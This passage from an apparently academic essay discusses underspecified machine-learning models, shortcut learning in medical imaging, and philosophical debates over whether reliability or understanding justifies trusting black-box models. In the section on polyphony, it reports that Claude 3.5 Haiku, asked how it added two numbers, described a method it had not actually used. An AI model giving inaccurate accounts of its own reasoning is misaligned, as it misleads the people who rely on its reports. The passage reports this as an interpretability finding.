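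Theory-driven models face the same problem. Before PROGRESA began, no family in the data received the school subsidy, so two models could have made the same predictions for every unsubsidized family and completely different predictions about the subsidy's effect. Todd and Wolpin could predict that effect only by assuming that a subsidy works like a lower wage.

### Models that differ only by chance

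D'Amour and colleagues had already found a milder version of this problem in ordinary models that had nothing planted in them. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out cases. To check for this, they trained the same model repeatedly with different random seeds, confirmed that the copies scored alike on the usual test, and then gave them harder tests.

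In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so a five-point gap between two copies would not be unusual. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones.

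Heavy pixelation is an artificial test, and the fall in the average was far larger than the differences between copies. On a crowdsourced set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the standard deviation only doubled, to about 0.2 points. But the researchers also found the pattern in models designed for clinics. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on images from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, absent from the training data, their predicted probabilities differed quite a lot in how well they matched the true rates of disease. Only 287 images came from that camera type, but chance alone was unlikely to explain the extra variation in accuracy across the ten copies.

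Later researchers found the same thing with other data. Jordan retrained an image classifier 1,000 times and separated real differences in quality from luck with the test photographs. The standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times, again changing only the seed. The share of words it got wrong differed between runs by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another collection. The run that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the others. Training on about twice as much speech, which was also more varied, reduced but didn't eliminate the seed's effect on accuracy gaps between groups of speakers.

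A buyer choosing between two models therefore needs to know how much each would change if its maker trained it again. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that claiming one medical imaging model beats another requires more evidence when this variation is taken into account.

Some evidence supports using held-out accuracy to choose between models. When researchers compare many models, those with higher held-out accuracy usually do better in new conditions too, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". But Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern arises because many of the test sets don't alter the misleading cues that would hurt a model in new conditions. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures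 from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that averaging can also produce the pattern, since they found groups of similar cases within the same test sets where it doesn't hold. Held-out accuracy may still be a fair guide to average performance in mildly different conditions, but a hospital can't assume that its patients resemble the average.

### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the outcome in the data but has no lasting connection to it. One well-known example comes from chest X-rays. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air, so many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" in hospital archives show a tube already in place. A network can learn to spot the tube, which is easier to see than a small collapse.

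*Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) describes a hypothetical archive in which 80% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) show a tube. Suppose a test set from this archive has 1,000 images, 100 of them with a pneumothorax, and 9 of the other 900 also show a tube. A model that detects only tubes would correctly classify 80 of the images with a pneumothorax and 891 of the others, for an accuracy of 97.1%.

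Suppose an emergency department uses the model on patients nobody has treated yet. None of them has a tube, so the model misses every collapsed lung. If one patient in ten has a collapsed lung, the model will still be 90% accurate, because it correctly clears everyone else. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, since the model is about 97% accurate on images like those in the archive. But doctors want the model to find patients who still need a tube, and its accuracy on the archive doesn't measure that, because the archive mostly shows patients who already have one.

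Unlike the scanner number in the example above, the presence of a tube varies within the test set, so a tester can find the problem by scoring the images without a tube separately. The model detects none of the 20 collapsed lungs in those images. But somebody first has to suspect the tube and record which images show one, and archives often lack that record. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) provides labels for tubes, made by non-experts, for part of a public collection of chest X-rays. Once people know about a shortcut, they can also weaken it. The tutorial suggests training on many X-rays that show a tube but no collapsed lung.

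D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can end up relying on a shortcut. Some lung collapses may be so small that the chest tube gives information the rest of the image lacks. The model with the highest held-out score then has to use the tube, so a modeller who picks by score will pick a faulty model. But if every collapse is visible to a careful reader, a model that uses only the lung could score just as well, and chance in training may decide which kind of model the modeller gets. In this second case, adding the right requirement can remove the shortcut without lowering the score.

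Ideally, a hospital could use its own unlabelled images to estimate in advance how much accuracy a model would lose there. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting a model's accuracy in new conditions. The methods failed on data where strong misleading cues defined the groups of cases, which is where a hospital would most need a warning.

### The six checks applied to a black box

The held-out test applies fully to a black-box model, but most of the other checks used on theory-driven models are either much weaker or don't apply.

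**Recovering known parameters** is not possible in any useful sense for a neural network, because many sets of weights describe the same model. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. A modeller can still simulate data from a known rule and check whether the trained network's predictions follow that rule, including for inputs beyond the range of the training data. This tests the training procedure but does not give the weights any meaning.

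Any fitted black box can be compared with the data, but a good fit means little. The neural networks that Fudenberg and his colleagues tested could fit the choices of almost any artificial subject, so a good fit to real people's choices would not have been surprising. A bad fit is more informative, because it suggests that the training went wrong.

Researchers can't check a black box's parameters against independent measurements, because nothing outside a network can be compared with an individual weight.

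Assumptions and components can be tested separately only in part, by checking assumptions about which inputs should matter. D'Amour and colleagues tested a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. They moved the whole record to a different time of day and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They reasoned that a model responding to the patient's body should still give much the same prediction. Its performance fell, and some copies of the model were much more sensitive to the changes than others. The model was relying partly on when and how staff ordered tests.

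Checking the components of a network is harder. A network might have matched McFadden's forecast of BART's share of trips, but planners could not have inspected it and found that it overestimated how far people would walk. Researchers are developing ways to identify what the parts of a network do, but according to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), current methods still have great difficulty detecting when a network relies on misleading cues.

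A black-box model often predicts held-out cases better than a theory-driven model, and the held-out test provides an equally strong guarantee for both.

Whether a black-box model can predict the effect of an intervention depends on the intervention. If a government raises children's wages and the network already takes wages as an input, a modeller can enter the new wages and later compare the forecast with what happened. The forecast may be poor, since the network could have learned a link between wages and schooling that has some other cause, but the test is fair. If the government introduces a subsidy that no family has ever received, the network has learned nothing about it. The modeller must supply an assumption from outside, as Todd and Wolpin did, and that assumption is a small piece of theory. People can also put a black box into use and measure what happens, but such a trial evaluates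 the decision to adopt the model and doesn't replace a forecast made beforehand.

### Theories are underdetermined too

A defender of black boxes can reply that theories have the same weakness, as the small schooling model did when every family faced the same wage. If several theories fit the data equally well but disagree about new conditions, it seems unfair to count underspecification only against learned models.

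D'Amour and colleagues give an example that supports this reply. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for an average of D days. If I is the number of people infected and S the number still susceptible in a population of N, then

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D.

Early on, almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Only this difference can be estimated from the early case counts, not β and D separately. For example, infections grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling every three and a half days, both when β = 0.6 and D = 2.5 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10. In this model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R is β multiplied by D. That is about 6% of the population for the first pair of values and 30% for the second. Hospitals would need very different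 numbers of beds in the two cases, and no held-out test on the early weeks could show which forecast to believe.

But D is how long a patient stays infectious, so doctors can measure it by following patients, and surveys of how often people meet can help to estimate β. Epidemiologists use such outside evidence to choose between parameter values that fit the case counts equally well. If patients turn out to be infectious for ten days, the forecast of a 6% peak is no longer credible, even in the early weeks of the epidemic. Researchers cannot choose between two of the 50 image classifiers by measuring one of their weights in the same way.

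This advantage has limits. It applies only to parameters that people can measure, and the Mexican schooling model has many that they can't. It also depends on the equations being right. D'Amour and colleagues generated their epidemic from the same model they fitted to it. In a real outbreak, people may change their behavior as cases rise, and an accurate value of D would not correct a forecast that left this out.

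Modellers can use outside knowledge to narrow the choice between learned models too. If a hospital knows that a kidney forecast should not depend on the time of day, it can make that a requirement. When D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time stamps, it did just as well on the usual held-out test. But somebody must first think to state the knowledge as a requirement on the model's inputs or behavior.

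A readable formula is not enough either. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 simple linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from people's genes. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, so each model could use different variants to represent the same stretches of DNA. The models predicted about equally well for the British population they were trained on. For people from other backgrounds, accuracy varied much more from model to model, and a model's rank in the British test was a poor predictor of its rank in the other test. Anyone could read every coefficient, but without knowing which variants affect eye pressure, they could not tell which model would still work elsewhere.

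## The view that reliability is enough

Some philosophers and medical researchers think that understanding a model generally matters less than people assume. They hold that a person is justified in relying on a model if there is good evidence that it is usually right about similar cases, even if nobody knows how it reaches its answers. People already treat many devices this way. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand, then gradually learn to trust the device.

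### From reliable beliefs to reliable algorithms

The philosophical basis for this view is *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On this theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it is usually right. A woman with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is, even if she knows nothing about the retina, while a man who believes it because of his horoscope is not justified, even if his belief turns out to be true.

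Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied reliabilism to computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person who cannot access and check every step that matters to the result. No human could do this for most scientific computing, so if justification required checking every step, scientists would have no good reason to believe their own simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore look for justification outside the computation, in evidence about how people built and tested the program.

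Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this view to learned models and calls it *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. "True" here means good enough for the purpose. Durán contrasts this with transparency, the view that a person is justified only if someone can show how the algorithm got from its inputs to the output.

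Durán means reliability as a tendency, so a thermometer may be reliable before anyone has used it, and ten correct readings by luck don't make it reliable. Since nobody can observe a tendency directly, people infer it from three types of what he calls reliability indicators. He illustrates them with BenevolentAI, a system that a team used in 2020 to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19. The search identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

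Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, tests on unfamiliar data and the methods' past record. BenevolentAI, for example, relied on a search algorithm that had worked well elsewhere. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.

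Scientific practice covers the expertise and established knowledge that go into a model. BenevolentAI's developers gave the system a network of known relationships between genes, diseases and drugs, so it could connect baricitinib with a protein that helps the virus enter cells.

Social scrutiny covers debate, replication and testing by other people. After the team announced its result, Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might also weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be dangerous for patients with weak immune systems. The team accepted this limit, and further laboratory work supported its original idea.

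### Why Durán rejects a track record alone

Durán's main example of a high score without justification is a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Wu and Zhang (2016) used identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, and they defend the work in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. Durán writes that the network classified about 95% of the photographs correctly, but that figure is the area under the curve (AUC), which was 0.954. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The accuracy was 89.51%, which is still high.

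Wu and Zhang also checked for overfitting by retraining the network on randomly assigned labels. Its accuracy fell to about 48%, no better than chance, so the original score did not come from memorising individual faces.

Durán still denies that anyone would be justified in believing a man is a criminal because the network classified him as one. He notes that Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets well while misdescribing how they move, and that developers can raise a model's score by choosing convenient data and settings. His main objection is that what counts as a crime depends on law and society, yet Wu and Zhang built the network without drawing on any research about crime. Durán calls this kind of work "just a bunch of data analysis". He adds that tracing the network's calculations would show how it reached its answer, but not whether a face is any basis for judging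 someone a criminal.

A simpler objection is that the test was bad. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* that the "criminal" photographs came from police sources and the others from the internet. Any consistent difference between the two sources would separate the groups perfectly. The random-label check could not detect this, because shuffling the labels also breaks their connection with the sources. In a similar study with a reported accuracy of 97%, every "criminal" image was a scan of a printed mugshot, while the rest were direct photographs of people. One of its authors told Bowyer and colleagues that they had agreed to retract it.

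The ground truth was also flawed. Bowyer and colleagues imagine photographs of one man before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. No labelling of the five images makes sense unless his face changes at one of these points or marked him as a criminal from the start. Wu and Zhang say they cropped the images to the face and took steps against differences between cameras. But they concede they couldn't control for social class, and that treating convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight".

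This makes the example weaker than Durán needs, because nobody had shown that the network was reliable. A harder case would be a network that remained as accurate on photographs taken under identical conditions. It might then reliably predict who gets convicted, perhaps because police and courts are more suspicious of certain faces. A reliabilist could accept its outputs as predictions of convictions and still reject them as claims about who commits crimes. Making that distinction requires knowing how courts work as well as how accurate the network was.

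### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex London argues that in medicine, tested accuracy should usually count for more than explanation. He accepts that we can expect a structural engineer to explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know the relevant causes well, but he argues that medicine is different.

1. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before they know why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and how it works is still uncertain.

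2. Plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Another false theory led doctors to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than the control group, and more of them died.

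3. Careful tests are therefore often more trustworthy than the theories behind a treatment. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last main stage of testing fail there.

4. Doctors' own judgements are often opaque. Patients differ from the people in clinical trials, so a doctor has to estimate how age or a second illness will change a drug's effect. She may not be able to say how she did it, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree.

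5. Less accurate models also harm patients, through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London concludes that where doctors know little about the causes, they shouldn't give up accuracy for an explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence of some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. Prince and Savulescu (2026), in *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*, describe a growing tension between regulators' strict rules and the potential benefits of black-box systems, such as more accurate diagnosis.

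The historical examples support London's first two premises, but drugs are an imperfect comparison for learned models. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, while a learned model may depend on local habits, as the kidney model did when it relied partly on when staff ordered tests. Also, doctors trust lithium because they have given it to patients and seen the results, but a held-out test only compares predictions with old records.

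London's recommendations largely meet this point. He wants developers to test a model on several data sets and then in trials against standard care, as researchers have since done with AI in mammography screening. Regulators would approve the model only for the tasks on which it had passed, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. His argument does not support a hospital that adopts a model because of its held-out score alone. In the case of mastectomy, surgeons went wrong by relying on a theory without testing it. They could have kept the theory as a hypothesis while running the trials, so the history does not count against explanation itself.

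London applies the same reasoning to a neural network that Caruana and colleagues found predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment kept more of them alive. London disagrees with the many people who take this case as proof that doctors need models they can interpret. He argues that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and would be dangerous only if doctors used it to decide who needed intensive care, a different task for which nobody had validated it. But a hospital can limit a model to the task it was validated for only if someone notices that the new task is different.

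### Is interpretability the right goal?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan thinks the demand for interpretability is confused. According to the summary of her argument in Pedeferri (2021), *Against Interpretability*, people who ask for an interpretable model may want to understand the prediction, the model's inner workings or the reasons that justify the prediction. She argues that a causal account of the inner workings does not supply those reasons, and compares it to asking a person why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons were firing.

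Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other goals, such as checking a model's accuracy or preventing discrimination, and that they should pursue those goals directly. A bank worried about discrimination could compare its model's error rates for different groups of customers without knowing how the model works. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, consider this argument hasty. They suggest that interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes at once. The bank might also want to know whether its model will work in a recession, and a single interpretable model could help with both problems. Krishnan says that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

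Shen offers a more exact account of what could replace it. Trust, he argues, makes sense only relative to a contract that specifies the cases a model will face, the tasks it must perform and what counts as success. A person's trust should then match

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behavior).

The evidence can include test results, attempts to make the model fail and mathematical proofs. For example, a developer can prove that some networks give the same output whatever order their inputs come in.

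Shen claims that being able to run a model at will is enough to judge whether to trust it, because the tester can then measure its performance on any data and task. He adds that for many real problems it is also necessary. Programmers test complicated software even after reading every line, and drug companies have to run trials no matter how convincing their theory is.

The first claim follows almost directly from Shen's definitions, but it leaves out the practical difficulty of getting correct answers to compare the model's outputs with. A hospital that wants to score a model on next winter's patients has to wait for next winter's diagnoses. The tester also has to think of the right inputs to try, such as the scanner number in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort and that seeing inside a model sometimes saves data. Someone who discovers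 that an image classifier identifies chocolate sauce by detecting spoons knows that it will fail on photographs of sauce without a spoon, and doesn't need to collect any to find out. He thinks such insights are much better at revealing faults than at establishing that a model will work.

Explanations can also mislead people. Shen cites experiments in which people relied more on a transparent model even when it performed worse, and were less able to correct its mistakes. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025), by medical researchers in Utrecht, raises a related concern about *post-hoc explanations*, which a second method produces after the black box has given its output. The paper argues that it is hard not to read these explanations as causal. Doctors may then trust a model because its explanation agrees with what they already believe, or dismiss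 a good model because it doesn't. The paper recommends basing trust on rigorous validation and on studies of whether using the model improves medical decisions.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how a good model can have a strange explanation. They simulated patients in whom age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. They then trained a model on 20,000 hospital patients and tested it on 100,000 more. Its probabilities were well calibrated and its AUC was 0.80. But SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the inputs, showed that older age lowered the model's predicted risk of kidney disease.

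For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 young people and 100 of 1,000 old people have kidney disease, and all of them go to hospital. Another 95 young people and 450 old people go for unrelated reasons. In the hospital, 50 of the 145 young patients have kidney disease (34%), compared with 100 of the 550 old patients (18%). The model's prediction of lower risk for older patients is therefore correct in the hospital, although age raises the risk in the population.

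SHAP also ranked insulin as the most important input. Insulin did not cause kidney disease in the simulation. It indicated diabetes, which did cause the disease but which Carriero and colleagues had left out of the model's inputs. A doctor who took the explanation as advice and stopped a patient's insulin would harm the patient. Still, a reader who understands the cause of the odd result for age can learn from it not to use the model outside hospitals.

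### Reliable over which cases?

The most difficult objection to reliabilism is that a process has no single rate of success. Suppose a model is right for 95% of a hospital's patients but only 60% of its transplant patients. A doctor with a transplant patient should use the 60% figure. But if her patient is also 80 years old and diabetic, the model may have yet another success rate for people like that. If she keeps narrowing the group until it contains only this patient, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and she won't know which until she learns the outcome.

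Wu and Zhang's figures show how much a model's measured reliability can depend on the group chosen. They assumed their network would flag 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and put the crime rate in China at 0.36%. At those rates, 10,000 men would include 36 criminals, and the network would flag 32 of them along with about 697 of the 9,964 other men. It would be right about 93% of all the men but only 4.4% of the men it flagged. A rule that never flagged anyone would be right 99.6% of the time. Wu and Zhang used the calculation to argue against applying the network in practice.

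Reliabilists can reply by naming the group. Shen would write it into the contract, and London into the model's approved uses. Durán accepts that some algorithms are only locally reliable. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. He describes it as successful in the United States, though he also cites reports that the claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Agreement with local doctors is a weak form of ground truth, but the gap was a good reason not to assume the American results would hold elsewhere.

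Developers can also test a model separately on the groups that matter and train it to do well on the worst-served group instead of on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring the model's accuracy for a group to within 5 percentage points takes about 740 patients from that group. If one patient in 200 belongs to the group, a random sample would have to include almost 150,000 people, but a hospital that looks for members of the group needs only the 740. Targeted testing stops being practical when the groups get very narrow. With just ten elderly diabetic transplant patients, the margin of error is 43 points.

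Another reply is that human experts have the same problem. Nobody knows how often a particular doctor is right about elderly diabetics with transplants either, and a model is easier to test on thousands of stored cases than a doctor is. This is a fair point against rejecting the model and simply trusting the doctor, but it doesn't help a doctor decide how far to trust the model for the patient in front of her.

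In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity in medical models as a problem only insofar as it may prevent people from making sure that a model works in new settings, or stop doctors and machines from making good decisions together. On this approach, a hospital needs to find the groups of patients for which the model's accuracy differs enough to change a decision, even if there is no need to identify the one correct group for each patient.

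But someone has to choose which groups to check. Testers compare patients by age, illness and type of scanner because they have reasons to think that these affect the disease or the images. A computer could search many groups, but the margin of error would widen, as it does when someone tests many models. It would rise from 13.6 points for one group of 100 patients to 23 points for 1,000 groups of that size. The search would also miss any characteristic that the hospital had not recorded.

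### Does expert judgement bring understanding back in?

Choosing the groups requires an understanding of the subject, and so do Durán's second and third indicators, which are whether a model draws on established science and whether experts find its outputs consistent with what they know. These indicators are close to the outside evidence that Sullivan says is needed to link a model to the world. Durán rejects only the further demand that someone follow the model's calculations. Opponents who say that trust needs understanding may therefore disagree with him less than they seem to, depending on whether they mean understanding of the subject or of the calculations.

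A stricter reliabilist could argue that expert understanding matters only as evidence that the tests were good, since experts notice bad labels and missing groups. On this view, a model built without any experts would deserve just as much trust if it passed the same tests. Durán doesn't go this far. He thinks a model with no connection to scientific knowledge is unlikely to deserve scientific standing, however accurate it is, unless researchers later connect its outputs to that knowledge. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI that found its drug by data analysis alone. Researchers would be justified in believing the drug worked only once they had related it to what they knew about COVID-19 and tested it in clinical trials. Most of the justification would then come from the trials, and the algorithm would mainly have suggested what to test.

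Durán admits that he has not settled how to weigh the indicators against one another when they conflict. This is a serious gap because they conflict in the cases that people disagree about. A black box that predicts better than any theory has excellent technical performance but little grounding in science.

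## The view that trust needs understanding

Other philosophers and scientists would not rely on a black box for important decisions, however well it predicts, until someone understood it better. Some want people to be able to follow how the model reaches its answers. Others want the model to track the structure of its subject, so that a diagnosis, for example, is based on the signs a disease produces rather than on one hospital's practices. A model can meet either demand without meeting the other.

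Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against requiring explanations from medical AI and found no consensus and no trend over time.

### Reading a model and tracking its subject

In *Stop comparing spells*, Mangalam and Kiyono (2026) argue that mechanisms matter in medicine. The "spells" are methods that researchers rank by performance without asking what they measure. Mangalam and Kiyono ask both whether a method is interpretable and whether it is *mechanistically valid*, meaning that it captures a real biological process and not merely a statistical pattern. A method is *interrogable* if people can probe its behavior, for example by changing its inputs, even when they can't read it.

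One of their examples is a formula that anyone can read but that may not describe the heart correctly. The QT interval on an electrocardiogram is roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to fire and recover. It shortens as the heart beats faster, so doctors correct it for heart rate before deciding whether it is dangerously long. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats, in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. Take a man with a heart rate of 100, so that his beats are 0.6 seconds apart, and a QT interval of 360 milliseconds:

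Bazett: 360/√0.6 = 465 milliseconds

Fridericia: 360/∛0.6 = 427 milliseconds

With a common cut-off of 450 for men, he is abnormal by the first formula and normal by the second. A researcher can't tell which is right by reading the formulas, but can see the need to test whether the interval really shrinks with the square root. Mangalam and Kiyono value interpretability mainly because it lets people argue about whether a method matches the biology, instead of having to accept it on faith or reject it.

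### A score for the patient in Bed 4

Mangalam and Kiyono's main example of a black box is a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hundreds of variables in hospital records. It gives a patient with normal vital signs and no obvious infection a 73% chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. They argue that what the doctor should do depends on why the network gave that score. It may have detected slight trends in the vital signs that come before sepsis, or the patient's age and medicines may simply resemble those of past sepsis patients. A doctor who cannot tell which can only follow the score or ignore it.

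That overstates her difficulty. If the network is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 patients with this score will develop sepsis, whatever the score is based on. But she can also see that the patient looks well, and she needs to know whether the score already takes this into account.

A chance of 73% means odds of 2.7 to 1. Suppose that, among patients with this score, looking well is four times as common in those who will not develop sepsis as in those who will. The doctor should then divide the odds by four, which lowers the chance to 40%. But if the network has used everything that makes the patient look well, her impression adds nothing and the chance is still 73%. Knowing what the network relied on would help her choose between these figures. The hospital could also find the answer without looking inside the network, if someone thought to record doctors' impressions next to the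 scores for many patients and count how many with each combination of score and impression developed sepsis.

Mangalam and Kiyono also consider a case that is harder for their view. One model uses five measurements with a clear physiological rationale and predicts 75% of cardiac arrests, while a black box predicts 85%. Of 200 patients about to have an arrest, the black box would identify 170 and the simpler model 150.

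They reply that such gaps often arise because researchers have put too little work into the interpretable model. They also say a hospital can question a black box before relying on it, by varying its inputs, studying its errors and testing it on different groups of patients. They warn that adopting black boxes in a hurry removes the incentive to find out which signals matter. They would accept the black box if serious attempts at an interpretable model had failed, the gain was substantial and people had probed the black box rigorously.

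These conditions bring them close to the reliabilists, who also want rigorous testing. The remaining disagreement is largely about who bears the burden of proof. Mangalam and Kiyono would require the developer of a black box to show that no interpretable model would be adequate, whereas London, arguing from the history of medicine, would require the critic to show that an explanation is worth the lost accuracy.

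Spotting one of the real failures that proponents of this view cite required less insight into the model than they recommend. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it predicted the cost of their care as a stand-in for their need. Anyone who asked what the algorithm was predicting could have questioned that choice without following its calculations. Users did need to understand health care, particularly why a patient's costs might not reflect how ill the patient was.

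### The reintroduction argument

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) focus on whether the model understands its subject. They argue that anyone deciding whether to trust a language model must face this question, and that people who avoid the word "understanding" reintroduce the idea under another name. In their example, a doctor consults a model about a puzzling case, and it proposes a diagnosis she had not expected.

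1. The doctor has to decide whether to trust this diagnosis for this patient.
2. A mathematical description of the network doesn't help, because the same description applies when the network gives an absurd answer.
3. An average score doesn't help enough. A model may get 95% of a standard set of test cases right by using shortcuts, and a sounder model may get the same score.
4. The doctor could look at the model's record on similar patients. But which patients count as similar depends on what is causing the illness, and she consulted the model because she doesn't know the cause.
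5. Her trust therefore has to rest on something that carries over from past cases to this one, and that can only be the process inside the model.
6. Whatever she might want to know about that process is something philosophers have used to define understanding. She might ask whether the model's answers depend on the factors that make a difference to the disease, or whether it can handle new kinds of cases. She might also ask whether its diagnosis fits what it says about treatment, or whether it has found a rule behind the cases it has seen.

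Queloz and Beckmann conclude that in asking whether to trust the diagnosis, the doctor is asking whether the model understands the disease.

The fourth step carries most of the weight. Suppose the patient has a fever, a rash and painful joints, caused either by an infection or by a reaction to a drug. The model is right about 97% of such infections but only 60% of such drug reactions. The doctor can't choose between the two figures without knowing the cause. But a reliabilist can point out that she doesn't have to. If 80% of past patients with these symptoms had an infection and 20% a drug reaction, the model was right about

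0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

of them. She can use this figure without knowing anything about the cause.

This reply works only if there are enough past patients with the same symptoms. With only a few, the margin of error is very wide. The doctor consulted the model because the case was unusual. The argument that trust needs understanding is therefore much stronger for rare cases than for routine ones, such as screening mammograms.

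A reliabilist might also accept the first five steps and deny that the last adds anything. Durán already treats reliability as a lasting tendency of an algorithm, and a tester can check for some signs of understanding without looking inside the model, for instance by changing a symptom and seeing whether the diagnosis changes as it should. Queloz and Beckmann accept such tests as evidence. But they think that, because of how language models produce answers, behavior alone cannot show why a model succeeded or failed.

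### Many mechanisms behind one answer

A teacher can usually assume that a student who can explain how to add two numbers can also add them and spot mistakes in other people's sums. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer. They call this *polyphony*.

They compare a language model to a jury that is replaced by a new panel every morning. Each panel stands for one layer of the network. The jurors read the notes that earlier panels left on a table and add their own, just as every layer reads and adds to the same list of numbers. Some jurors have relevant expertise, and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody is in charge, but the final panel has to deliver a single verdict.

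Researchers have traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in schools, which is a correct method but not the one Claude had used.

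The final-digit rule is part of a sound procedure, but an investigator who found only that rule might conclude that the model could not really add. It would also be a mistake to assume that a model goes wrong whenever one good mechanism is inactive, because it may have others. Chen and colleagues searched the language model GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that was enough to perform a task, and found several sets with little overlap.

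A correct answer does not prove that a model's mechanism is good, either. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but it relied partly on actors' names, and changing a name often reversed its classification. A model can also have a good mechanism and still give a wrong answer. Some language models contain a mechanism that correctly determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms respond to whether the premises are plausible and can override it. Those models are less likely to accept a valid argument that begins with an implausible premise, such as "All apples are vegetations."

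Queloz and Beckmann therefore replace the question of whether a model understands with four others. Does the model contain sound machinery for the task, meaning internal states and steps that match the relevant parts of the subject? Does the case at hand activate that machinery? Does the model apply it correctly? Does the machinery control the answer?

A medical example from Lindsey and colleagues shows what a good result would look like. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. Its leading answer was disturbed vision, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the description had not named. They traced the model's internal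 activity and found that the symptoms activated a representation of preeclampsia, which activated representations of its other signs. When they suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of bile disorders, which the model had also represented as a possible diagnosis.

This is good evidence that the model used the disease to get from one set of symptoms to the other. But it comes from a single case and an approximate reconstruction of the network, and Queloz and Beckmann claim only that it supports trust for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. Researchers could in principle trace the answer a doctor has just received, which would give her information that no past record can provide.

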